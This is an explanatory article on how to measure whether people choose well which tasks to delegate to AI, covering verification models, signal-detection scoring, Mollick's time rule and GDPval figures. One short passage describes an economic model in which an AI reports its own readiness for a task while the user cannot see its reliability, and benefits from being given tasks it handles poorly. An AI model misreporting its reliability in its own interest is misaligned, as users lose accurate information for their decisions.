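# Measuring whether people choose the right tasks to hand to AI

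## Handing over a task versus accepting an answer

Delegation to artificial intelligence (AI) means giving a task to an AI system before seeing its output. People who use a chatbot at work do this many times a day, and they also choose, often without noticing, to keep every task they don't hand over. Delegation judgement is the ability to tell which tasks will go better with the AI and which without it. Researchers have measured this ability less often than they have measured how well people judge an AI's answers.

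A biology teacher has a free afternoon to finish four jobs: writing a quiz on the latest chapter, marking thirty short written answers, replying to a worried parent, and turning a term of handwritten attendance notes into a table. She gives the quiz to a chatbot and keeps the rest for herself. This choice is delegation. The chatbot returns ten questions, and she deletes two that fall outside the syllabus and uses the other eight. This later decision is reliance, which means accepting or using an AI output that one has already seen.

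The teacher keeps the reply to the parent as her own task. She asks the chatbot for a few ways to open a difficult letter, reads them, and then writes the letter herself. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) calls this consultation, in which a person looks for information or ideas but keeps full control of the final decision.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses the word delegation more broadly, to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the work. The teacher transfers none of these. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026) observes that a question paper that strays from the prescribed textbook is the teacher's error once it reaches the class. The narrow sense suits measurement better, because an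 experimenter can see more easily whether someone handed over a task than who is answerable for it.

Some AI tools let people decide only whether to hand over a task, or only whether to accept an answer. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes a negotiation game in which players could use an AI adviser, which recommended a move they could accept or revise, or an AI delegate, which made the move for them without letting them veto it. Players who used the delegate decided only whether to hand over the move. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) use the word "delegate" only for an AI that acts without anyone reviewing its choice, such as an assistant that books tickets or answers email. When a code editor suggests the next line unprompted, the programmer decides only whether to accept it.

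Some studies use "delegation" for accepting an answer that is already on the screen. Biswas and colleagues also describe delegation as accepting the AI's output, but their participants chose who should answer each question and saw the AI's answer only afterwards, so they were delegating in the strict sense. It is safest to classify a study by what participants could see when they chose, rather than by its label.

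### Why careful checking does not rescue a bad handover

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a simple model to show that delegation matters even when people check what comes back. In the model, a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and then verify the result, which means checking it for errors. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself.

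Write *w* for the worker's chance of doing the task correctly, *a* for the AI's chance, *d* for the probability that the worker delegates, and *φ* for the chance that her check catches an AI error. The probability that the task ends well is then

(1 − *d*)*w* + *da* + *d*(1 − *a*)*φw*.

The three terms cover the worker succeeding alone, the AI succeeding, and the worker catching and fixing an AI failure. In one illustration, Huang and colleagues set the worker's chance of succeeding alone (*w*) at 0.75 and the AI's chance of succeeding (*a*) at 0.65. Delegating without any check then succeeds 65% of the time, compared with 75% for working by hand. A check that catches half the errors raises the success rate of delegating to about 78%, and a perfect check raises it to about 91%.

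Checking also takes time, which can make delegation slower than doing the task by hand. Suppose the check catches every error and running the AI takes negligible time. If the task takes *t* minutes by hand, the check takes *v* minutes, and the AI succeeds with probability *a*, delegation takes *v* + (1 − *a*)*t* minutes on average, because the worker must redo every failure. Delegation therefore saves time only when *v* is less than *at*. For a one-hour task, the check must take under 54 minutes if the AI succeeds nine times in ten, and under 12 minutes if it succeeds twice in ten. In the second case, a worker who spends 20 minutes on a flawless check will need 68 minutes on average. She gains some accuracy because the AI occasionally succeeds where she would have failed, but if she delegated to save time, she would have done better to keep the task.

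A flawless check also takes more effort than a partial one. Huang and colleagues assume that each additional bit of checking is harder than the last. A first look picks up the obvious mistakes, while a deeper one may mean redoing a calculation or asking a specialist. The assumption is plausible and fits Farooq and colleagues' interviews with teachers and school heads in Punjab, Pakistan. Checking AI output took subject knowledge as well as time, and private schools gave teachers more support for it than government schools did. Waiting for the AI can also reduce the time for review. In the negotiation game in *Choose Your Agent*, the AI took an average of 10.55 seconds to respond, or 18.3% of the time a player had for a decision, which left players with an adviser that much less time to review its recommendation.

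*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI suggestions influenced what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, even though they kept final approval. This is another reason to doubt that review can undo a handover. For example, a teacher who edits an AI-drafted quiz may end up with a sound quiz that differs from the one she would have written herself.

The discussion so far concerns over-delegation, which means handing over a task that would have gone better if kept. The opposite mistake is under-delegation, which means keeping a task that would have gone better with the AI. Checking can't correct this mistake because there is no AI answer to accept or reject. For example, the teacher spends fifty minutes copying attendance notes into a table, when perhaps the chatbot would have read a photograph of them correctly in one minute. In the formula, setting *d* to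 zero removes every term that contains *φ*, so her skill at catching errors makes no difference.

The usual measures of reliance don't capture this loss. Experimenters typically count how often people accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. These counts leave out tasks that people keep, so someone could get a perfect reliance score and still waste hours on tasks they should have handed to AI.

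### Kinds of task and single instances

When the teacher kept the thirty written answers to mark herself, she made one choice about a kind of task, marking. She could instead have given the chatbot some of the answers and kept the rest. Each answer is an instance, or single case, of that kind of task, and choosing among instances is a different and usually finer skill than choosing among kinds.

The difference can matter a good deal. Suppose 25 of the answers are ordinary and five are unusual. The chatbot would mark 24 of the ordinary answers and one of the unusual ones correctly, for a total of 25. The teacher would mark 22 of the ordinary answers and four of the unusual ones correctly, for a total of 26. If she must hand over all the answers or none, she is right to keep them, because she would mark one more correctly than the chatbot. If she can sort them, she can give the chatbot the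 ordinary answers and mark the unusual ones herself, and 28 of the 30 will be marked correctly.

A person can only choose which tasks to hand over based on what she can see. For example, a driver deciding whether to switch on a self-driving system may not know that there is a hidden driveway round the next bend. Greenwood and colleagues model this limit mathematically. Each situation in their model has a set of yes-or-no features, of which the person observes some and the machine observes others. Four features make sixteen possible situations, but a person who sees only two of the features can distinguish just four groups of four situations. She has to make the same choice for every situation in a group, so she compares the machine's average performance across the group with her own. She therefore over-delegates or under-delegates within the group, even when she makes the best choice her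 information allows.

The kinds of task people hand over also affect which AI is worth having. Greenwood and colleagues imagine a flight-booking agent that people use for holidays but never for business trips, because the right business booking depends on an employer's travel rules. The designer would then be right to tune the agent for holidays, even if that made it worse at business travel. They prove that the AI that performs best on its own can be far less useful than one suited to the tasks people actually hand over.

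A kind of task can also be too broad a unit to measure. Of the 13 teachers whom Farooq and colleagues interviewed, nine accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but none accepted AI-drafted learning objectives, which are part of a lesson plan. The teachers tended to hand over a component when an outside standard, such as a textbook or a marking scheme, defined a correct result and they could apply it themselves. Several government-school teachers, however, would not let AI mark quizzes that came with answer keys, because they expected students to look for signs of the teacher's own effort. The teachers described what they did or would do, and nobody observed them at work, but their accounts suggest that a study that asks only about "lesson planning" will treat several decisions as one.

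A worker cannot hand over every task below a certain level of difficulty, because AI can do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to people. This uneven boundary of AI ability is called the jagged frontier, a name that comes from an experiment with management consultants.

### From lists of abilities to surveys of preference

Engineers were deciding which tasks to give to machines long before chatbots existed, though at first they decided on the worker's behalf. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that compared people with the machines of the day in eleven statements. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints them. People seemed better in six statements, which covered abilities such as detecting faint sights and sounds, improvising, reasoning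 from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines seemed better in the other five, which covered fast and forceful responses, routine repetition, deduction and calculation, holding information briefly and then erasing it, and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list was a rule for function allocation, the engineering term for dividing work between people and machines. Engineers would automate whatever the machine did better and leave the rest to the operator.

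Fitts and his co-authors were more careful than many of their readers. They added that nobody could foresee what machines might do in the future, and they recognised that cost, training and keeping up skills might matter too. Critics later objected that the list left out differences between individuals, the organisation around them, and tasks that people and machines both do well or both don't. Some rejected the whole exercise because, they argued, people and computers have no fixed strengths to compare, and automating one thing changes what people are good and bad at. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory that captures the main pattern in automation, which is that a function goes to the machine when the machine performs it better. That seems fair, but the list deals only in broad kinds of ability, and it was meant for the designer of a control room, who could decide once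 what to automate, while the teacher has to decide again for every job.

Later work turned from what machines can do to what people want them to do. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed four factors behind a person's willingness to delegate:

- motivation, or how much the person enjoys the task, wants to master it or values it;
- difficulty, including the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill the task needs;
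- risk, meaning the chance of failure, the harm it would do and the need to hold someone accountable;
- trust in the AI's ability, in its explanations and in its regard for the person's interests.

Lubars and Tan assembled 100 tasks from academic papers, the media and everyday life, and recruited American participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant saw one task at random, rated it on the components of these factors, and then chose among four arrangements: no AI, a person leading with AI help, an AI leading with human help, and full automation. In one version of the survey, participants imagined doing the task themselves. In the other, they imagined asking someone else to do it, which allowed for work such as medical diagnosis. This second version left out the questions on motivation. They collected 1,000 responses, five for each task in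 each version, and kept 992.

Participants mostly wanted a person to lead and the AI to help. On a scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (full automation), none of the 100 tasks had an average that rounded to 4. Trust, meaning belief in the AI's ability to do the task, was the best predictor of willingness to delegate, with a correlation of 0.52 in the personal version and 0.59 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match. People were less willing to delegate tasks they thought needed social skill or creativity. Risk and motivation showed no reliable correlation after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests, though motivation may still matter in particular cases. Reading a bedtime story to one's child averaged 1.8 and scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3.0, despite fairly similar ratings for the AI's ability. The averages for single tasks are unreliable because each task had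 only five answers and participants agreed very little, but the general reluctance to automate fully is much better supported.

More recent surveys have had similar results. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 uses of AI agents at work and at home. People were more willing to automate travel and communication than health care or professional work, and their willingness again rose with their trust in the agent. Many respondents described, in their own words, letting the AI do much of a task while they kept oversight or the final say.

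These surveys record what people prefer to delegate, which is worth knowing for its own sake. A parent who would rather read the bedtime story is not making a mistake, however well a machine could read it. But a preference based on a belief about the AI's ability can be mistaken, and the surveys cannot detect this. Lubars and Tan acknowledge that they did not consider how well people or machines perform. An audit of 844 occupational tasks, which Wheeler and colleagues summarise, came a little closer to detecting such mistakes by comparing workers' wishes with experts' views. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human control than the experts thought technically necessary. Both are still opinions, and finding out who was right would require doing the tasks with each level of human control and comparing the results.

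## What counts as the right choice and how to score it

Suppose someone has run such a comparison and knows how often a particular worker and a particular AI would succeed at each of six tasks. If we ignore for now how long the tasks take and count every success as equally valuable, the right choice is to give each task to whichever of the two is more likely to succeed.

| Task | Worker's chance | AI's chance | Better choice | Worker's choice | Expected loss |
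|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | keep | keep | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.95 | delegate | keep | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | delegate | delegate | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | keep | delegate | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | delegate | delegate | 0 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.90 | delegate | delegate | 0 |

Adding up the chances in a column gives the expected number of successes, which is 3.5 if the worker does every task and 4.25 if the AI does. The best allocation gives each task to whichever has the higher chance of success, for an expected total of 4.95. The worker in the table keeps the first two tasks and hands over the other four, for an expected total of 4.5.

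That beats either party working alone, but the AI would have managed 4.25 without any decision from her. The share of the possible gain allows for this. It measures how far her choices move the result from the better party working alone towards the best allocation:

(4.5 − 4.25) / (4.95 − 4.25) = 0.25 / 0.70 ≈ 36%.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls the numerator of this fraction the "gross complementarity gain" and calculates it from errors instead of successes. Dividing by the available gain makes scores comparable across different sets of tasks. For example, a gain of 0.25 successes is good if the most she could have gained was 0.3, but poor if it was 2.

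The missing 0.45 comes from two mistakes. Handing over task 4 is over-delegation and loses 0.30 of a success, while keeping task 2 is under-delegation and loses another 0.15. Yet she hands over four tasks, the same number as in the best allocation, so an employer who tracked only how much work went to the AI would miss both mistakes. Other ways of dividing the same six tasks also show how little an employer can learn from the delegation rate.

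| Tasks handed over | Delegation rate | Expected successes | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 6 (best allocation) | 67% | 4.95 | 100% |
| 3, 5, 6 | 50% | 4.80 | 79% |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 67% | 4.50 | 36% |
| all six | 100% | 4.25 | 0% |
| 3, 5 | 33% | 4.20 | −7% |
| none | 0% | 3.50 | −107% |

The share is hard to score well on, and someone with some skill at choosing can still score below zero. A person who hands over only tasks 3 and 5 never gives away a task she should have kept, but she does slightly worse than if she had sent everything to the AI. Picking four tasks at random would give 4.0 successes on average, a share of −36%.

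There is still a good reason to start from the better party. When a test allows AI, a candidate can simply submit whatever the AI produces, as Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. They call the success rate of the best such low-effort strategy the "AI floor". In the example, sending everything to the AI succeeds 71% of the time, so a plain count of successes would give a respectable mark to someone who never thought about which tasks to hand over.

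The share is undefined when one party is better at every task. If the AI were also better than the worker at tasks 1 and 4, the best allocation would give every task to the AI, and the formula would divide by zero. The share is also unstable when the possible gain is small. In both cases, the expected loss, measured in successes, is safer to report.

Her actual results would be a poor measure of how well she chose. Even if the chances in the table are exactly right, luck will typically move her count by almost one success in either direction (the standard deviation is 0.87), while her choices add only a quarter of a success on average compared with handing everything over. An experimenter does better to score the choices against the chances than to count how the six tasks turned out. Handing over task 2 then counts as right even when the AI fails, which happens one time in twenty.

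### Separating judgement from willingness to delegate

Two people can reach the same score even if one delegates almost everything and the other delegates only when she feels sure. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs two rates. The hit rate is the proportion of tasks that a person should delegate and does. The false-alarm rate is the proportion of tasks that they should keep but delegate. The worker in the first table has a hit rate of three in four and a false-alarm rate of one in two.

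A hit rate means little without the other figure, because anyone can reach 100% by delegating everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines the two into one measure of discrimination:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The theory assumes that a person forms a rough impression of how much better the AI would be at each task and delegates whenever that impression passes a threshold. *d′* is the distance between her average impression of the tasks better delegated and her average impression of the tasks better kept, measured in standard deviations of the noise in her impressions. Lowering the threshold raises both rates but does not change *d′*.

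In a hypothetical example, Ana and Ben each sort 100 tasks, 50 of which are better delegated. Ana delegates 42 of those 50 and 25 of the others, for rates of 84% and 50%. Ben delegates 25 and 8, for rates of 50% and 16%. Ana delegates 67 tasks in total and Ben 33, but both have a *d′* of about 1, so they are equally good at telling the two kinds of task apart. Someone who delegated two thirds of each group at random would match Ana's overall delegation rate but have a *d′* of zero. The average of the *z* values for a person's two rates measures willingness to delegate, and is about 0.5 for Ana and −0.5 for Ben.

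Small sets of tasks are a problem because a person can easily delegate all or none of the tasks in a group, and *z* is infinite at 100% and 0%. A common correction adds half a case to the number delegated in each group and one case to the size of the group. For someone who delegates all six tasks in the example, the corrected rates are 4.5 out of 5 and 2.5 out of 3. These give a *d′* of 0.31, even though the person has shown no judgement. The score is above zero because four tasks are better delegated and only two are better kept; it would be zero if the groups were the same size. Experimenters who use this correction should balance the groups and include far more than six tasks.

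Research on reliance uses the same terms with a different meaning. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the hit rate is the probability of accepting correct AI advice, and the false-alarm rate is the probability of accepting wrong advice. The study inferred acceptance by comparing the decisions of people who saw advice with those of a control group who did not. Peh and colleagues apply signal detection to checking.

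*d′* also treats every mistake alike, although the worker lost twice as much from her mistake on task 4 as from the one on task 2. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) shows how to account for the size of each mistake. It concerns people who receive an AI recommendation, and it separates the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from failing to tell cases apart. The benchmark is what a rational decision-maker would earn on the same decision task. The same distinction can be applied to delegation. The worker who handed over tasks 3, 4, 5 and 6 delegated the right number, so her whole loss of 0.45 comes from choosing the wrong ones. The worker who handed over 3, 5 and 6 chose the three tasks on which the AI's advantage was greatest, and lost 0.15 only because she delegated one task too few. The two workers therefore need different advice.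 Experiments on image classification have scored people in much this way, since researchers can find out how well the person and the AI each do on every image.

### Adding effort and the cost of failure

People delegate to save effort as well as to get better results, and so far effort has cost nothing. The model by Huang and colleagues, whose formula for success appeared earlier, includes it. Keep *d*, *a* and *φ* for the chances that she delegates, that the AI succeeds and that she catches its error, and write *k* for the effort of doing the task by hand and *v* for the effort of checking. If running the AI costs nothing, her expected effort is

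(1 − *d*)*k* + *d*[*v* + (1 − *a*)*φk*].

She spends *k* doing the task by hand. If she delegates it, she spends *v* checking the result, plus *k* whenever she catches an error and redoes the task.

The worker and the institution that employs her each weigh this effort against the result. If *P* is the chance that the task ends well, the default values in the model give

worker's payoff = 8*P* − 6(1 − *P*) − effort,

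institution's payoff = 14*P* − 12(1 − *P*) − 0.3 × effort.

The points are invented units, but in many jobs the institution plausibly has more at stake than the worker and bears only part of the worker's effort. The effort of doing a task by hand depends on what Huang and colleagues call execution efficiency, which ranges from 0 to 1. At an efficiency of 0.5, *k* is 2.5. The worker's chance of success is again 0.75 and the AI's is 0.65.

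| How the worker does the task | Chance of success | Effort | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegated, unchecked | 65% | 0 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegated, checked by a good checker | 80% | 1.2 | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Unchecked delegation saves the worker 2.5 points of effort but lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. Success is worth 14 points more to her than failure, so she loses 1.4 points from the drop and comes out 1.1 ahead overall. For the institution, success is worth 26 points more than failure, so it loses 2.6 points from the same drop. It values her saved effort at only 0.75 points, so it comes out 1.85 behind. Both the worker and the institution know the true chances and have calculated correctly.

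The last row of the table describes a worker with a verification reliability of 1, where verification reliability measures how effectively checking effort catches errors. Her best policy is to put 0.68 points of effort into checking, which catches 58% of the AI's errors. Both she and the institution do better than with manual work, but the institution would benefit if she checked harder. At the model's maximum effort of one point, the institution's payoff would rise from 8.5 to 9.0, while hers would fall by less than 0.1.

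The worker's best policy is always to do the task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A slow worker delegates regardless of her skill at checking, and checks only if she is good enough at it to justify the effort. A fast worker delegates only if she can check well enough to make it worthwhile. With the default values, the line between slow and fast is an efficiency of 0.72. At that efficiency, doing the task by hand takes 1.4 points of effort, which equals the points she would expect to lose from the lower chance of success if she delegated without checking.

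Her behaviour changes abruptly at that line. A poor checker, with a verification reliability of 0.1, works by hand if her efficiency is 0.73, and the institution receives about 7.1. If her efficiency is 0.71, she delegates everything unchecked and the institution receives 4.9, although her own payoff barely changes. Her payoff is linear in *d*, so if delegating some of the time is better for her than working by hand, delegating all of the time is better still. Huang and colleagues can make the change more gradual by adding a penalty that grows with the square of the amount delegated, which leads some workers to delegate part of the time. The default version probably exaggerates how suddenly real people change, but it explains how two workers of nearly equal ability could produce very different results for an employer.

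Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, found this kind of switch when an AI model did the checking. The model reviewed short financial briefs that another AI had drafted, and could look up figures in company filings. Its instructions counted a lookup as three minutes lost and a missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine lines of a brief was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. Lijo told the model the true error rate, which varied between batches. In 96% of reviews, the model checked either every line or none, and it switched from none to all somewhere between error rates of 2% and 5%. The result is weak evidence about people, because it comes from one model doing the arithmetic in its instructions.

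In the Huang model, improving the AI or a worker's checking skill can lower the institution's payoff. When the AI's chance of success is 0.65, a poor checker with an efficiency of 0.8 works by hand, and the institution's payoff is 7.2. If the AI's chance of success rises to 0.70, she switches to unchecked delegation, and the payoff falls to 6.2. When the checking reliability of a worker with the same efficiency rises above about 0.35, she switches from manual work to checked delegation, and the payoff falls slightly, from 7.2 to 7.0.

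These workers all judge the AI's success rate correctly. Suppose instead that the poor checker with an efficiency of 0.8 believes the AI succeeds 70% of the time, when the true rate is still 65%. She delegates, which is a mistake by both her standard and the institution's, because her payoff falls from 3.5 to 3.1 and the institution's falls from 7.2 to 4.9. Lijo's AI reviewer could make the same error. Lijo told it that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true rate was 30%. It then looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. No wrong figures got through when it had the true rate.

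Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to a clinician who read 38 sets of chest X-rays, once alone and once with an AI's output. A reading counted as successful if it matched the experts' labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with the AI, but took about a third less time with the AI. The AI alone scored 36.8%. According to the fitted model, this clinician should have worked alone. Huang and colleagues offer the case as an illustration, not a test of the model. The result is fragile because, to estimate how much a correct reading mattered to the clinician, they had to assume that the clinician was already doing the ideal amount of checking.

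### Whose interests the score uses

The worker who delegates without checking, for a payoff of 3.1, makes the right choice by her own standard but the wrong one by her employer's. A low score on the employer's standard could mean that she can't tell what the AI does well, or that she can tell but has little reason to care. Training might fix the first problem, but to fix the second, the employer would have to change what she stands to gain or lose. If she could catch no errors, the gap between success and failure would have to be worth 25 points to her, up from 14, before she preferred to do the task by hand. Anyone who reports a score for delegation judgement therefore has to state whose gains and losses were used to calculate it.

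Lijo's model of checking expresses the same conflict in minutes. Suppose an error in a draft takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but 600 minutes to deal with if it is missed. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the AI's drafts are wrong more than 5/(600 − 10) of the time, or about 0.85%. But somebody else often spends those 600 minutes. If the worker spends only 60 of them, her own threshold is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. She can sensibly stop checking an AI that is wrong one time in ten, but her colleagues will then spend far longer on the errors than she saved.

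The AI, or the company behind it, can also have a stake in the choice. *Delegation and Oversight* (2026) presents an economic model in which an AI reports whether it is ready to take on a task, and the user cannot observe how reliable it is. Within a certain range of reliability, the AI benefits from being given the task, but a user who knew how reliable it was would do the task themselves. A product maker who counted every handover as a success would be scoring people by what benefits the AI.

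A person's own standard seems the natural place to start when studying her judgement, because it measures whether she chose well given what she was trying to achieve. But it is harder to apply than an employer's standard, which is easier to write down. Some people keep a task because they enjoy it or want to stay in practice, and an experimenter who sees only time and accuracy will record that as under-delegation. Researchers can report scores against both standards, and the difference will show how much of the poor delegation is due to incentives.

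### When time is short

Even with an agreed standard, the right choice for one task depends on the worker's other tasks. Suppose that each of the six tasks takes her an hour if she keeps it and no time if she delegates it. She is better than the AI at tasks 1 and 4. If she has only one hour, she should keep task 1, where she raises the chance of success by 0.40, and delegate task 4, where she would raise it by only 0.30. That gives 4.65 expected successes, compared with 4.55 if she keeps task 4 and delegates task 1. So delegating task 4, which counted as over-delegation in the first table, is correct when she has only one hour. Economists call this principle comparative advantage, and it implies that people should do the work where their advantage is largest, even if that means giving away other work they would do well.

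But the worker in the first table had two hours and spent one of them on task 2, which the AI was better at, so lack of time does not excuse her choice.

If tasks differ in length, the margin per hour matters more than the margin itself. If task 1 took four hours and task 4 took one, she would gain 0.10 per hour on task 1 and 0.30 per hour on task 4. With only one hour available, she could finish only task 4 anyway. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) applies this reasoning to large sets of cases with a fixed budget of human effort. It gives each case a triage score based on how much the expected error would change if the algorithm handled the case instead of people. The algorithm handles a chosen fraction of the cases alone, and people divide their effort evenly among the rest. Even simple versions of this method did better than relying entirely on people or entirely on the algorithm.

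A person's choices should be scored against the best allocation possible within the same limits. With one hour available, the best allocation yields 4.65 instead of 4.95, and the possible gain over the AI alone falls from 0.70 to 0.40. Measuring a busy person against what she could have done with unlimited time would make her look worse at choosing than she is. If the freed time has uses outside the set of tasks, the experimenter needs an exchange rate between time and accuracy. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* calculates a "net" gain by subtracting the cost of working with the AI, multiplied by a conversion factor, from the improvement in accuracy. Someone still has to choose the factor, and there is no neutral way to do it.

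### Mollick's rule and where it fails

Few people at work will compute triage scores. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, offers a simpler method in *Management as AI superpower*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing. The decision to hand a task to AI depends on three quantities: how long the task would take the person (*H*), how likely the AI is to produce something acceptable on a given attempt (*p*), and how long it takes to request, wait for and evaluate the AI's output (*A*).

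If the person tries the AI once and does the task herself when it fails, she spends *A* + (1 − *p*)*H* on average. As with the flawless check described earlier, this saves time only when *A* is less than *pH*. If she keeps trying until the AI succeeds, she spends *A*/*p* on average, which saves time under the same condition. The rule is therefore to delegate when the chance of success, *p*, is greater than *A*/*H*, the AI's overhead as a fraction of the time the task takes by hand.

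Mollick gives the example of a one-hour task that takes half an hour to check. The AI must succeed more than half the time to save anything, and at a 60% success rate the average saving is only six minutes. For a ten-hour task with three hours of overhead, a 30% chance of success is enough to break even.

Mollick supports the rule with GDPval, an OpenAI test built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared unlabeled AI and professional work on 220 tasks. The tasks took professionals 404 minutes on average, and reviewing an AI attempt took 109, so the break-even chance of success is about 27%. GPT-4o beat the human work 12.5% of the time. By the arithmetic above, an expert who tried it once on each task would work at 0.87 times her normal speed, and one who kept trying would work at 0.46 times. GPT-5 won 39% of the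 time, which would raise those speeds to 1.12 and 1.39 times normal. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated these speeds from averages and did not time anyone working this way.

By the time of Mollick's essay, GPT-5.2 was winning or tying 72% of comparisons. Mollick calculates that trying it on every seven-hour task, with an hour for evaluation, would save three hours on average. Those inputs give about four hours, unless writing the prompt takes another hour. The three-hour figure follows from the times in the GDPval paper, which are 404 minutes per task and 109 minutes per review. With those times, the 84.9% win-or-tie rate that OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-5.5* would save nearly four hours. Lijo points out that as long as an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing every 404-minute task, even a perfect and instant AI cannot make the work more than 3.7 times faster.

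The rule works well enough when the person would succeed if she did the task herself, she can recognise a bad output, and a bad output is worthless. Real tasks often violate at least one of these conditions. In task 6, for example, the worker succeeds 30% of the time and the AI 90%. If the task takes her 20 minutes by hand and 25 minutes to prompt and check, under the rule she should keep it, saving five minutes but usually getting it wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations also leave out the possibility that the professional's own work is unsatisfactory.

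Uncaught errors are a bigger problem for the rule, because they make delegation look faster than it is. Lijo compares two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks it against the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other sends it on with the errors after six minutes. Measured by time alone, the careless analyst saved more. Lijo proposes reporting how long an uncaught error would have to take to fix before it cancels the saving. If an AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks, it is worth using only when an error takes less than 18/0.03 minutes, or ten hours, to fix. An error in a slide deck may take much less than that, but one in a prescription could do far more harm than ten hours of saved work would justify. Experts who graded a sample of the GPT-5 outputs that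 had lost to human work judged roughly 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The time savings in the GDPval paper don't account for such cases.

By contrast, assuming that a failed output is worthless understates the time AI saves, because a person can often repair a draft in a fraction of the time it would take to start again. Lijo recalculated the figure for GPT-5 with repair times ranging from zero to a complete redo, and found that a single attempt could speed up the work by a factor of 1.12 to 3.56. The GDPval paper reports the lower figure. The rule can also give too much weight to waiting time, since someone with other work to do loses little while the AI runs.

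Another problem is that the formula *A*/*p* gives every attempt the same chance of success, even after earlier failures. Suppose the AI always succeeds at half of a person's tasks and always fails at the other half. Its average chance of success is 50%, but retrying the tasks it fails will never work, so the formula underestimates the effort they require. Patwardhan and colleagues think their own formula overestimates effort, because people improve their prompts after a failure and review faster with practice. Both errors can occur, on different tasks, and it makes sense to give up early when an attempt fails in the same way twice.

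The three quantities also change together. A longer task raises *H*, which favours delegation, but in GDPval the models' win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and declined steadily as tasks grew longer. A person who expects AI to succeed as often on a ten-hour task as it did on her short ones will delegate too readily. Expertise also affects all three. Mollick notes that experts write better instructions and spot faults sooner. They usually also do the task faster themselves, so an expert and a beginner can make opposite choices about the same task and both be right.

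The probability of success also depends on what the person will accept. GDPval compared AI output with one professional's work. Epoch AI, a research group, graded models on its own staff's tasks by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including two newer ones, met the standard for an employee. The 65% average is not the probability of success in Mollick's rule, because a draft can meet two thirds of the requirements every time and never be fit to send. *p* may be close to zero for someone who needs finished work at Epoch's standard, but it could be close to one for someone who wants a draft to build on.

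## Finding out which tasks the AI does better

The six-task example used invented success rates. In a real study, researchers have to build an answer key that records how well each task would go if the person kept it and how well it would go if she delegated it. This is difficult because each task is normally either kept or delegated, so only one of the two results can be observed.

You can't tell from ordinary work records which tasks the AI does better, because people don't choose at random which tasks to hand over. The worker in the example kept tasks 1 and 2, which she was best at, and delegated the other four. Across all six, she would succeed 58% of the time and the AI 71%. But her records would show, on average, an 85% success rate for her on the tasks she kept and 70% for the AI on the tasks she delegated, so her manager might conclude that she was better than the AI. The records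 wouldn't show that she would have succeeded only 45% of the time on the four tasks she delegated.

Random assignment removes this bias. If chance decides who uses AI on a task, the groups will be alike on average in everything else, so a large enough difference in their results must come from the AI. Researchers usually need a separate group of people for each way of working, because nobody can do a task afresh after finishing it once. To have an 80% chance of telling a success rate of 70% from one of 80%, they need about 290 people in each group, and the result covers a single task. METR, a research group that tests AI models, randomised tasks instead of people in its trials with software developers. This takes fewer people but measures the average effect of AI across tasks.

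### The experiment with 758 consultants

The term "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), a randomized experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. The consultants used GPT-4, the most capable model available in mid-2023. The journal version came out in March 2026, but its scores reflect what a much older model could do.

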